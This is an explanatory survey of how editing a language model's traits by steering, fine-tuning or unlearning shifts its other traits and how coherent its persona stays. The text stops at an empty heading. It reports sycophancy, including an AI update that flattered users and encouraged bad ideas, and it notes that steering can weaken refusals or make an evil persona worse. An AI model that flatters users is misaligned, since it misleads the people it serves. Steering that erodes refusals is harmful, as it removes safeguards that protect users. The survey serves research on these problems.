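# Persona coherence after a language model's values or dispositions are edited

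## What a model's persona is and how it is edited

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to present users with a recognisable character. Persona coherence is the degree to which a model behaves as one consistent character. It matters most when developers change a trained model's character, for instance to make it less deferential or more cautious. Editing one trait may leave the others unchanged or shift many of them together. It may also make the model act like one character in some replies and a different one in the rest.

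Developers often want to reduce sycophancy, which Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) define in *Don't Blame The Preferences* as a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a case from April 2025, when OpenAI tuned an update of GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. The update encouraged bad ideas so freely that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Suppose a developer wants to make a model like this one less sycophantic without changing anything else about it.

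### From many characters to one

Yang and colleagues describe the standard training pipeline in three stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Finally, preference alignment trains it using human judgements of which response is better. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

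A language model learns to simulate characters during pretraining. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same promotion, it has to predict what each of them will do, which depends on what each knows and wants. Continuing a speech or a forum argument requires the same kind of prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares a pretrained model to an author who must work out the psychology of the people in a story. The paper uses "persona" for any character that a model can simulate in this way.

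A pretrained model can work as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". The model continues the dialogue with whatever the Assistant would plausibly say next. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, to make the Assistant's turns more helpful and accurate. Some of this training may target character directly. With Claude 3, Anthropic added a step it calls character training to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The default character that results from post-training is the Assistant persona.

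Researchers have no agreed definition of a persona in a language model, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. A workable definition is the traits, values and manner that persist across a model's responses and, together with the situation, predict its behaviour. This definition allows for changes of manner. In an example from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona.

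### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their account of this process the persona selection model, or PSM, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining leaves a network with a distribution over characters that the Assistant might turn out to be: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each post-training example, an input x paired with an output y, then serves as evidence about which of them it is. Characters who would have answered x with y gain weight, and characters who would have answered differently lose it. The update resembles Bayes' rule:

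P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Here c is a candidate character, P(c) is its weight before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would give that answer. The result is a revised distribution over characters, which the text of each conversation narrows further. Marks and colleagues think that the strict reading, on which fine-tuning is only this kind of conditioning, is probably too strong for the evidence.

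If the developer trains the model on examples in which the Assistant tells users that their business plans will lose money, PSM implies that several personas become more likely. A candid adviser would give such answers, but so would a habitual pessimist, a contrarian who objects to every plan, or someone who dislikes the user. This is a reason to expect the edit to affect other behavior too, because the model comes to resemble the sort of person who would write those answers.

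PSM gives much less guidance on whether the result is a single persona. The weight might settle on the candid adviser, or it might stay split between the adviser and the contrarian, in which case chance or a detail of the prompt could determine which one produces the reply. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that PSM does not predict how coherent a persona induced by fine-tuning will be, or whether that persona fully explains what the model does. Marks and colleagues expressly decline to claim that the Assistant is a single persona, consistent across contexts.

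When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. One guess is that the network has learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, and fails to reconcile them. This is plausible, but it explains the incoherence only after it has appeared. The theory is compatible with both a consistent Assistant and a self-contradicting one, so observing either gives it little support.

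It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour PSM covers. In what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters inside it pursue goals. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. In a middle view, a simple routing mechanism picks which character to enact. These differences matter for editing because, if there is a router, an edit could change when each character appears without changing the characters themselves. Some accounts don't involve personas at all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two such accounts of why harmful behaviour spreads after narrow fine-tuning, one of which attributes the spread to stronger instruction-following combined with perceived hostile intent. A developer can test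 for coherence without choosing among these theories, because coherence is a matter of observable behaviour.

### Three kinds of edit

A post-hoc edit is a deliberate change to the values or dispositions of a model that already has an Assistant persona. A developer could write "be frank" in the prompt, but Lambert puts prompting at the bottom of his scale of control over character, as surprisingly effective but not stable. The edits below change the model's computation or its weights.

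Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it runs and leaves the weights alone. At each layer of the network, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Steering replaces it:

h' = h + αv

In this formula, h is the original activation, v is a direction (a list of numbers of the same length) that corresponds to a trait, α sets how hard to push, and h' is what the next layer receives. To find v for sycophancy, the developer has the model answer questions under prompts that call for flattery, then under prompts that suppress it, averages the activations for each set of answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. The resulting v points towards flattery, so a negative α pushes the model away from it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues build their directions this way and call them persona vectors. A related direction,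 the Assistant Axis, tracks how close a model is to its default persona. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) adds the steering vector at every token of the prompt and the response, while *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) adds it only as the model writes. In this basic form of steering, the model gets the same kind of push whether the user asks for feedback on a poem or for the boiling point of water, and switching the push off restores the original model.

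Fine-tuning takes in examples, here perhaps weak essays paired with frank reviews, and changes the weights until such reviews become more probable. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples of only one kind of task or behaviour. A cheap and common method is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + γBA

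where W stays frozen, γ is a constant, and training alters only A and B, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter does nothing. At rank one, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, has about three million trainable numbers. The product BA multiplies whatever activation reaches it, which means that the size and direction of the change depend on the text. An adapter can thus learn to act on essays and stay nearly silent on arithmetic. It can also learn a distinction that nobody intended, because the examples fix what the model should do with weak essays and leave its behaviour everywhere else to generalisation.

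Unlearning takes in two sets of data: a forget set, which shows what the model should stop doing, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. Training changes the weights to minimise a sum whose general form appears in *LEAF-OPD* (2026):

L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term falls as the unwanted behaviour disappears, the second rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Developers use the method to remove both knowledge, such as hazardous biology, and dispositions. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes deception as something a model does in certain contexts rather than something it knows. Sycophancy is similar, since there is no fact to delete. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) therefore pair each sycophantic reply in the forget set with a benign reply in the retain set that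 shares its prompt or context, so that the two differ mainly in flattery. By the criteria in *LACUNA* (2026), unlearning succeeds if outputs on the forget prompts change substantially, the change carries over to paraphrases, outputs on the retain prompts stay similar, and the procedure takes fewer resources than retraining. A model could meet all four criteria and still describe its own character inaccurately.

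### Five ways for a character to hold together

Persona coherence comes in five kinds, and an edited model can pass on one and fail on another.

A model's description of itself should match its behaviour. The developer's model would be inconsistent if it told users that it never flatters and then called a hopeless business plan inspired, or if it criticised frankly but described itself as endlessly supportive.

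A model should give compatible answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Chat models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so some variation between replies is normal and harmless. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) counts answers as incoherent when no single agent could sincerely stand behind all of them. It makes exceptions for ambiguous questions and for cases where the model has no preference between the options. Neither exception would apply if the edited model read the same ruinous plan in twenty fresh conversations, warned the user against it in eleven and urged him to invest his savings in the other nine.

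A coherent persona is also consistent between contexts. An edited model might correct a false claim about history when a student makes it, but endorse the same claim when the user mentions a professorship. A character that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues is a conditional persona. This kind of coherence is the hardest to define. It requires stable values as well as predictable behavior, because a model whose character includes deferring to professors is still predictable from its persona and the situation. A model that values accuracy can speak more gently to a grieving user, but changing the facts to suit a user's job title is hard to reconcile with that value.

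A similar problem is persona drift, a movement away from the default persona during a conversation. Suppose the edited model rejects the business plan in its second reply and calls it brilliant in its thirtieth. This is drift if the user has only repeated how much the plan means to him, but not if he has since produced a signed contract from a large customer, because the contract gives the model new information.

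The last kind concerns whether values and beliefs fit one another. An edit could give the developer's model a new preference for candour over comfort but leave in place an old belief, from its original training, that a good assistant never discourages anyone. The model could not act on both when an honest answer would be discouraging. It might still state each of them reliably, in every context and every time someone asks, so only a question that involves both would expose the conflict.

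### Text coherence and selectivity

Papers on editing often report a score for "coherence", but as Graham and colleagues note, the word commonly describes whether an individual response is intelligible. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, have a second model grade each output from 0 to 100 for both the trait in question and coherence in this sense, and drop outputs that score too low on either. This filter is necessary because steering too strongly can make a model repeat itself or produce malformed text. But it doesn't measure whether the persona is coherent, so a model could get the top score for text coherence even if it condemned a plan in one conversation and praised it in the next.

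Selectivity is the degree to which an edit changes only its target. For steering, Ong and colleagues call the change in the steered behaviour the self-effect and a change in any other behaviour a cross-effect, so a perfectly selective edit would have a self-effect and no cross-effects. A side effect is any change in something other than the target, so what counts as one depends on how the developer defines the target. Sycophancy, for example, has unclear boundaries. Yang and colleagues test separately for giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A developer who cares only about the first may regard a loss of emotional reassurance as damage, while one who cares about all three may regard it as part of the intended change.

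An edit can be unselective and still leave a coherent character. Suppose the developer's model stops flattering but also becomes curt, pessimistic and quick to refuse. If it describes itself as curt, behaves that way in every setting and stays that way for fifty turns, the developer hasn't got the intended result, but the model has one character and users can learn what to expect from it. A selective edit can leave the model inconsistent, even though it looks better on a standard set of tests. For example, flattery may fall by half on average with no change in other traits, but the average hides the fact that the model is completely frank in half of its replies and flatters as much as ever in the rest.

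To measure selectivity, the developer compares the edited model with the original, trait by trait. Measuring coherence means checking whether the edited model is consistent across repetitions, settings and turns, and whether its self-reports match its behavior. The original model needs the same coherence checks, because an unedited Assistant may also be inconsistent.

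## How activation steering changes traits it was not aimed at

Steering is convenient for studying side effects because a developer can run the same model on the same prompts with and without the vector. For example, if the developer subtracts a sycophancy vector from the model's activations and flattery falls, the replies may also become shorter or include fewer examples. Several teams have measured how often such side effects occur.

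### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual way to build a steering vector starts from a short description of a trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a strong language model to turn each description into five pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions given before a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. In one pair, the first prompt asks for established methods and the second for novel ones. The model under study answers half of the questions under both prompts, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under the two. The researchers hold back the other questions to test whether the vector works.

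Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of what concerns the topic. Any other systematic difference between the sets remains. If the frank answers in the sample also tend to be shorter, the vector will encode some brevity as well as frankness.

The procedure yields a different vector at every layer, and the choice of layer matters a lot. Feng and colleagues tested five of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, at a fixed strength. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average trait score was 71 at layer 20 and between 50 and 57 at the other four. Carelessness scored 84 at layer 20 and at most 18 at the others. Ong and colleagues picked one layer per model, near the middle of the range where steering worked, and used it for every behaviour.

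The developer must then choose a strength, α. Ong and colleagues scaled each vector to length one and multiplied it by a constant that made strengths comparable between layers. For each behaviour, they looked for the widest range of α, from negative to positive, in which the text did not degenerate, meaning that it was at most 20% more surprising to the unsteered model and not too repetitive. The same strength can change some traits much more than others. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, α = 1 raised carelessness from 3 to 84 but self-interest only from 8 to 13. Dependability barely changed because it was already at 94.

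Some variants of steering apply the vector only during training, or cap an activation only when it leaves its normal range.

### Sixty-seven behaviours

Ong and colleagues made the most systematic study of how steering one behaviour changes others. They covered 67 behaviours, ranging from coding and tutoring to emotional support and safety, in three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the behaviours are working habits, such as taking initiative or giving examples, rather than traits in the psychological sense. The team steered only with vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen, but measured all 67 behaviours each time.

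The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. One entry gives the effect of steering towards minimal answers on how much the model uses examples. To compute it, the researchers take 96 prompts, sixteen from each of six sets: vague requests, coding, questions about documents, upset users, fiction, and requests on the border of harmful. For every prompt the model writes four replies at each of five strengths. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scores each of these twenty replies from 1 to 4 for use of examples. The researchers fit a straight line through the twenty scores, with strength on the horizontal axis, and take its slope, β. The entry is the average slope over the prompts:

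M_ij = (1/96) · Σ_p β_ijp

Here i is the steered behaviour, j the measured one and p the prompt. Since some behaviours tolerate stronger steering than others, the researchers then multiply by w_i, the width of the usable range:

Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij

If the usable range runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and the average slope is 5 points per unit of strength, Δ is 0.4 points. For minimal answers and examples on Gemma-3-4B, Δ was −0.92, about a third of the full scoring range. A full matrix takes about 128,000 replies per model.

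The team tested each effect for statistical significance by comparing its average slope with the slope's variation across prompts, correcting for the thousands of tests. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations alone is not enough to produce such effects. Some vectors changed many more behaviours than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

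The side effects also resemble one another. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It runs from elaborate replies, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step support, to short, punchy ones. The team estimated that each matrix has about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled its entries.

The effects do not seem to arise simply because the judge gives long replies higher scores on many scales at once. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance, and a model based on response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. About half of the significant effects also stayed largely the same after the researchers removed the pattern.

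A shared shift of this kind could still leave the model with a consistent character if it becomes terse on every subject. The matrix does not show whether this happens, because each entry averages over very different prompts. Ong and colleagues also analyzed the six sets of prompts separately on Gemma-3-4B, but departures from a pair's average effect reproduced poorly, with a correlation of 0.28 between halves of the data. These data therefore would not reliably show a side effect that was strong with upset users and absent in coding.

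The scores are also somewhat uncertain. A second judge model from another family ranked replies very similarly to the first, with a correlation of 0.93, but one researcher's blind ratings met the team's standard of agreement on only four of fifteen behaviours.

Steering towards harmless traits can also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that, in some models, a personality that is safe when produced by prompting can be unsafe when produced by steering.

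### Predicting a side effect before steering

Measuring a whole matrix takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict side effects from the vectors. They commonly use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The assumption is that if the frankness vector points partly along the pessimism vector, steering towards frankness should make the model more pessimistic.

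On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer covers the doubtful points, while an answer full of doubts may not cover the subject. Among pairs of traits where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs in this way. Most of these reversals held up when the researchers retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

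Cosine similarity does not depend on the order of the two vectors:

cos(v_i, v_j) = cos(v_j, v_i)

Any forecast based only on the cosine must therefore be the same in both directions. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, a forecast of either sign gets one of them wrong. Any other symmetric measure would have the same problem. The cosine also predicts effects poorly across the rest of the matrix. Raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several variants reached 23%.

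Ong and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the two behaviours differently. They represent the steered behaviour by its vector, v_i, because that is what the developer adds. For the measured behaviour they train a probe, r_j, a linear formula that estimates the judge's score from activations four or five layers further on. They also fit a matrix, W, that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer. All of this uses between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies per model, with no steering. The forecast is an inner product:

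forecast_ij = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

W carries the added vector v_i to the layer where the probe r_j reads it. A positive value of ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩ predicts that behaviour j will increase, and a negative value predicts that it will decrease. Swapping the behaviours gives ⟨W v_j, r_i⟩, which can have the opposite sign because it uses a different vector and a different probe.

The team tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects they had withheld. Among the tenth of side effects that it forecast to be largest, it got the direction right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored between 50% and 58%. Raw cosine did nearly as well on its own most confident tenth, with 66%, 75% and 67% right, and the difference was not statistically significant on any model. Cosine fails on opposite-sign pairs, but these are a minority, so it can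 still do well on the cases where it is most confident.

The new method's advantage is clearer in ranking all of a vector's side effects, from the largest increase to the largest decrease. For new vectors, its rank correlation with the measured order was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. The method also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

Neither method predicts the size of a side effect well, since size depends mostly on the behaviour being measured. Some behaviours change no matter which trait the developer steers. If a developer can check only five behaviours for a new vector, choosing the five that changed most under earlier vectors finds one of the largest 10% of side effects 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 25% to 34% for the propagation forecast. But this simpler rule requires an existing matrix for that model, and it doesn't predict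 the direction in which a behaviour will change.

### Whether personality traits are separable

One might expect broad personality traits to be more independent than habits of style such as terseness and initiative. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues argue that a model represents these traits as approximately orthogonal directions, meaning they are nearly at right angles to each other. A developer could then combine traits by arithmetic, for instance by adding an outgoing vector to a compassionate one.

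Their geometric evidence is mixed. They extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions. The vectors for calm and dependable had a cosine similarity of 0.75, and those for outgoing and careless had a cosine similarity of 0.64. They attribute such overlaps to associations in the training text, where calm people are often reliable.

The behavioural evidence is stronger. One experiment held the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the compassionate vector. For each unit of the compassionate vector's strength, agreeableness changed by 5.3 points on the 100-point scale and extraversion by 0.6. But the outgoing vector had already raised extraversion to about 85, which left limited room for a further increase.

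In another experiment, the researchers used the nervous vector alone and measured carelessness, a trait whose vector overlaps with the nervous one. Nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. Side effects also added up when the researchers combined vectors. Applied separately, the inventive and nervous vectors raised carelessness by 0.7 and 7.7 points from a baseline of 2.8. Applied together, they raised it by 8.4 points to 11.2, which is the sum of the separate increases.

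Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, reached a different conclusion by measuring every pair of Big Five traits. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down each trait, had the models answer interview-style personality questions, and asked a judge model to score all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated the experiment with altered vectors. The most thorough alteration, called symmetric orthonormalisation, adjusts the five directions together until every pair is exactly at right angles:

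⟨v_i, v_j⟩ = 0 for every i ≠ j

The side effects remained. The table gives the results for Llama after this step, rounded to one decimal place. Each number is the score under upward steering minus the score under downward steering, so the largest possible value is 4.

| Steered trait | Change in agreeableness | Change in conscientiousness | Change in extraversion | Change in neuroticism | Change in openness |
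|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreeableness | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | −3.1 | 2.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.6 | 2.9 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 1.4 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.9 |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.6 | 3.3 | −1.4 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.9 |

On average, steering moved the targeted trait by 3.1 points and an untargeted trait by 2.2, but steering openness changed extraversion slightly more than openness itself. Steering also lowered fluency relative to scores from the group's earlier work, for example from 4.9 to 3.8 when they steered extraversion upwards.

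Another alteration, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, did worse. It takes the directions in order and removes from each one its overlap with those before it, so the result depends on the order. After this change, the vector meant to raise conscientiousness on Llama lowered it by 3 points.

The forecasting formula of Ong and colleagues suggests why making steering vectors orthogonal is not enough to prevent side effects. Orthogonalisation sets ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ to zero at the layer where the developer intervenes, but the side effect depends on something closer to ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩, after several more layers of computation, which the procedure does not force to zero. Bhandari and colleagues point to correlations between traits in the training data as an explanation.

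The results differ partly because the teams tested different combinations of traits. Feng and colleagues measured side effects for a few combinations and found them to be between a tenth and a fifth of the intended effect. Bhandari and colleagues measured all twenty and found side effects about two thirds as large as the intended effect on Llama, but they also used different models and a different way of making vectors. Their judge may also have exaggerated the overlap if it scored warm, lively replies higher on openness and lower on neuroticism. They did not check its scores against human raters, whereas Feng and colleagues did so on 200 replies and found a correlation of 0.91. Even so, checking the angle between two traits' vectors doesn't prove that the traits will move separately. *PERSONA* shows that some pairs nearly do, but developers have to measure behaviour to find out which.

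A model may still have a recognisable character after steering changes traits it was not aimed at. In the table, steering openness upward also makes the model more sociable, organised and agreeable, and less anxious. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as movement along a broader social axis. It is easy to imagine a person with this combination of traits, but the experiment did not test whether the model would keep them from one setting to the next.

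Feng and colleagues came closer to testing consistency. They built 100 dialogues of eight scenarios each, featuring a character, such as a food-truck owner, whose mood changes, and had the model set new steering strengths at every turn. A judge preferred the steered reply for consistency with the role in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but the preferred reply could still contain contradictions.

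### Loss of text coherence at high strength

If the developer keeps increasing the steering strength, the text eventually becomes incoherent. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Steering at the Source*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for text coherence, meaning clarity without confusion or fabrication. Text coherence fell sooner and more steeply when the team amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to amplification pushing the model towards text unlike anything it normally writes.

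The collapse barely showed up on standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths that made the written replies incoherent. This is probably because picking an option requires very little writing, so a model can retain the knowledge and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph.

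Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, also proved unreliable. The researchers computed it by running the steered text through the unsteered model and measuring how predictable each token was. This doesn't directly assess meaning, and text that repeats one phrase can be very predictable. On Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally in both steering directions, although coherence did not. On Llama, it tracked the loss of coherence more closely. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only at steering strengths higher than those at which the replies had already broken down.

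Feng and colleagues report that their turn-by-turn steering left MMLU almost unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.70 against 0.71. But the model set the steering strength close to zero on those questions, so the result is little evidence that steering at full strength would leave the score unchanged.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from adding the vector to the residual stream, as developers usually do. The residual stream is a running total that later layers take as input. Each layer has an attention part, made of parallel heads that gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to this total. The total mixes information about character with knowledge, grammar and much else.

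To find where the persona enters, the team computed persona vectors before and after each part of each layer. The vector's direction in the residual stream turned sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, the team scored each head by the inner product between its contribution to the persona vector and the vector for the whole attention part. In each model, the same three heads, which the team calls Style Modulation Heads, ranked highest for all six personas.

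As a check, they gave Qwen prompts that asked for a persona and switched off high-scoring heads, starting with these three. Qwen then expressed the persona much less, while text coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Switching off random heads had no such effect.

The researchers then compared five places to steer by the average trait score each could reach while text coherence stayed at 80 or above. When the goal was to make Qwen humorous, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward part. Across the twelve conditions, amplifying and suppressing each persona, steering the heads worked best in eleven on Qwen and nine on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were amplifying the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better. In two larger models, the important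 heads were spread over several layers, so the method may be harder to apply there.

Steering only selected heads preserves text quality at strengths that would otherwise ruin it. But all six personas use the same heads, so choosing the heads cannot by itself separate one trait from another, such as humour from passion. Izawa and colleagues measured the target trait, text quality and general abilities, but did not report whether amplifying one persona also brought out the others.

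### The same direction under different personas

A vector's effect can also depend on which character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices they estimated each task's utility, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that task. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations, using only the default Assistant persona. The probe's weights form a direction they call the preference vector.

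Researchers added a steering vector to the tokens that described one task and subtracted it from those that described the other. The probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to about 99% at the strongest positive one.

The researchers next prompted the model to play six other characters: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has inner experience, and an evil character. The same vector moved the choices of all six, from about 5% to 95% on average. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. The vector seems to represent something like "good by the current character's standards" rather than a fixed set of things to like. The researchers could also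 use it to make the evil character choose harmless tasks against its instructions, which suggests that the vector does not merely strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

In free-form answers, positive steering appeared to make the evil character more evil and the contrarian more contrary. Under the default Assistant persona, it did not measurably increase evilness, though at higher strength the model became more assertive and refused some tasks as beneath it. An edit that looks harmless on the default persona could therefore make a prompted character worse and widen existing differences between contexts. A cross-effect matrix measured on ordinary assistant replies would not show this.

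It is unclear how general the finding is. Gilg and colleagues could not reproduce the steering effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Transfer between personas was also less reliable when the character came from training rather than a prompt. The probe did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA adapters. But between the default Assistant and a sadistic character fine-tuned into the large Qwen model, the correlations were −0.10 one way and 0.05 the other, compared with a typical 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted personas on Gemma. Developers can't assume that a direction found before fine-tuning still has the same meaning afterward.

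## How training one trait or value moves the others

The cross-effect matrix for steering shows which behaviours move together, but not which ones should. For human values, psychologists have a theory of which should move together. It predicts that a change in one value will raise some values and lower others, and researchers have used it to study how training changes a model.

### Values as a circle

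In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise. He arranges them in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour openness to change, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism.

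Conflicts between values arise from everyday decisions. Someone who gives up a steady job to sail round the world pursues stimulation at the expense of security. Schwartz (2022) considers some of these conflicts, such as that between power and universalism, to be nearly universal.

If a person comes to care more about security, the theory predicts that they will also care more about conformity and less about stimulation. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested such predictions on people in *Changing, priming, and acting on values* (2009). When they changed one set of values, compatible values became more important, incompatible ones became less important, and unrelated ones stayed the same. So it would be unusual for one of a person's values to change without affecting any others. Language models learn from human writing, so their values might be related in the same way, but that has to be measured.

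### The Value Alignment Tax

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measured how changing one of Schwartz's ten values in a model affects the other nine. Its dataset has 264 generated everyday scenes, two for each combination of twelve countries and eleven topics such as work, religion and family. The ten values divide into 56 narrower ones, and each scene has one action that expresses each narrower value and one that goes against it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making breakfast. Pouring plenty of maple syrup over the pancakes expresses hedonism, and cooking for the children instead of having a coffee goes against it.

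The model rates each action from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. They reverse the sign for actions that go against a value, so approving of the syrup and disapproving of the skipped coffee both count towards hedonism. A value's score, E, is the average of these adjusted ratings. The researchers compare each scene's ratings before and after an intervention.

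The simplest measure of a side effect is the average change in another value, divided by the size of the change in the target. Chen and Shen call it the gain-normalised deviation:

GND(w) = (E_after(w) − E_before(w)) / |E_after(v) − E_before(v)|

Here v is the target value and w is any other. To take an illustrative example with invented numbers, suppose that training raises a model's security score from 0.30 to 0.50, a gain of 0.20. Conformity rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and stimulation falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The deviations are

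conformity: 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3

stimulation: −0.10 / 0.20 = −0.5

For every point of security gained, the model gains 0.3 points of conformity and loses 0.5 points of stimulation. Dividing the shifts in other values by the gain in the target value makes weak and strong interventions comparable, but the result becomes unstable when the target barely moves. One reported gain was only 0.02, so a shift of 0.02 in another value would have produced a deviation of 1.

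The second measure is whether two values change in the same scenes. For each value, the researchers list its change in every scene. They then compute the rank correlation between each pair of lists and put the results in a ten-by-ten coupling matrix, R. A high entry for security and conformity means security rose most in the scenes where conformity rose most. This differs from an average side effect. If training raised each value by a constant amount across scenes, both averages would rise, but there would be no variation between scenes to correlate.

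### What the coupling scores mean

Chen and Shen summarise the matrix in a single score, nVAT, the normalised Value Alignment Tax. As printed, the formula is

nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and 10 is the number of values. The entries on the diagonal of R compare each value with itself, so they all equal 1. If the sum includes them, ten completely independent values give √10 / √10 = 1, and no score can be lower. Yet the reported scores run from about 0.09 to 0.16.

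The likeliest explanation is that the calculation leaves out the diagonal, as the paper's heatmaps do. That leaves 90 entries. If each has the size r, the score is

√(90r²) / √10 = 3r

and a typical score of 0.12 implies a typical correlation of only 0.04. If the researchers also divided by 10 instead of √10, the implied correlation is about 0.13. On either reading, the change in one value accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the change of another.

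Correlations this small could easily arise by chance. The test set has about 80 scenes, and two unrelated lists of 80 numbers typically show a correlation of around 0.11, positive or negative. With 600 numbers, the figure is about 0.04. Chen and Shen checked that their scores hold up when they resample the scenes or use a different correlation measure, but these checks do not replace a comparison with shuffled data. There is some evidence that the scores are more than noise. When Chen and Shen trained the same model at three different settings, much the same values were most strongly coupled, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.78. But they compared all three trained versions with the same untrained model, and errors in its ratings would make the results look alike.

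### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference optimisation

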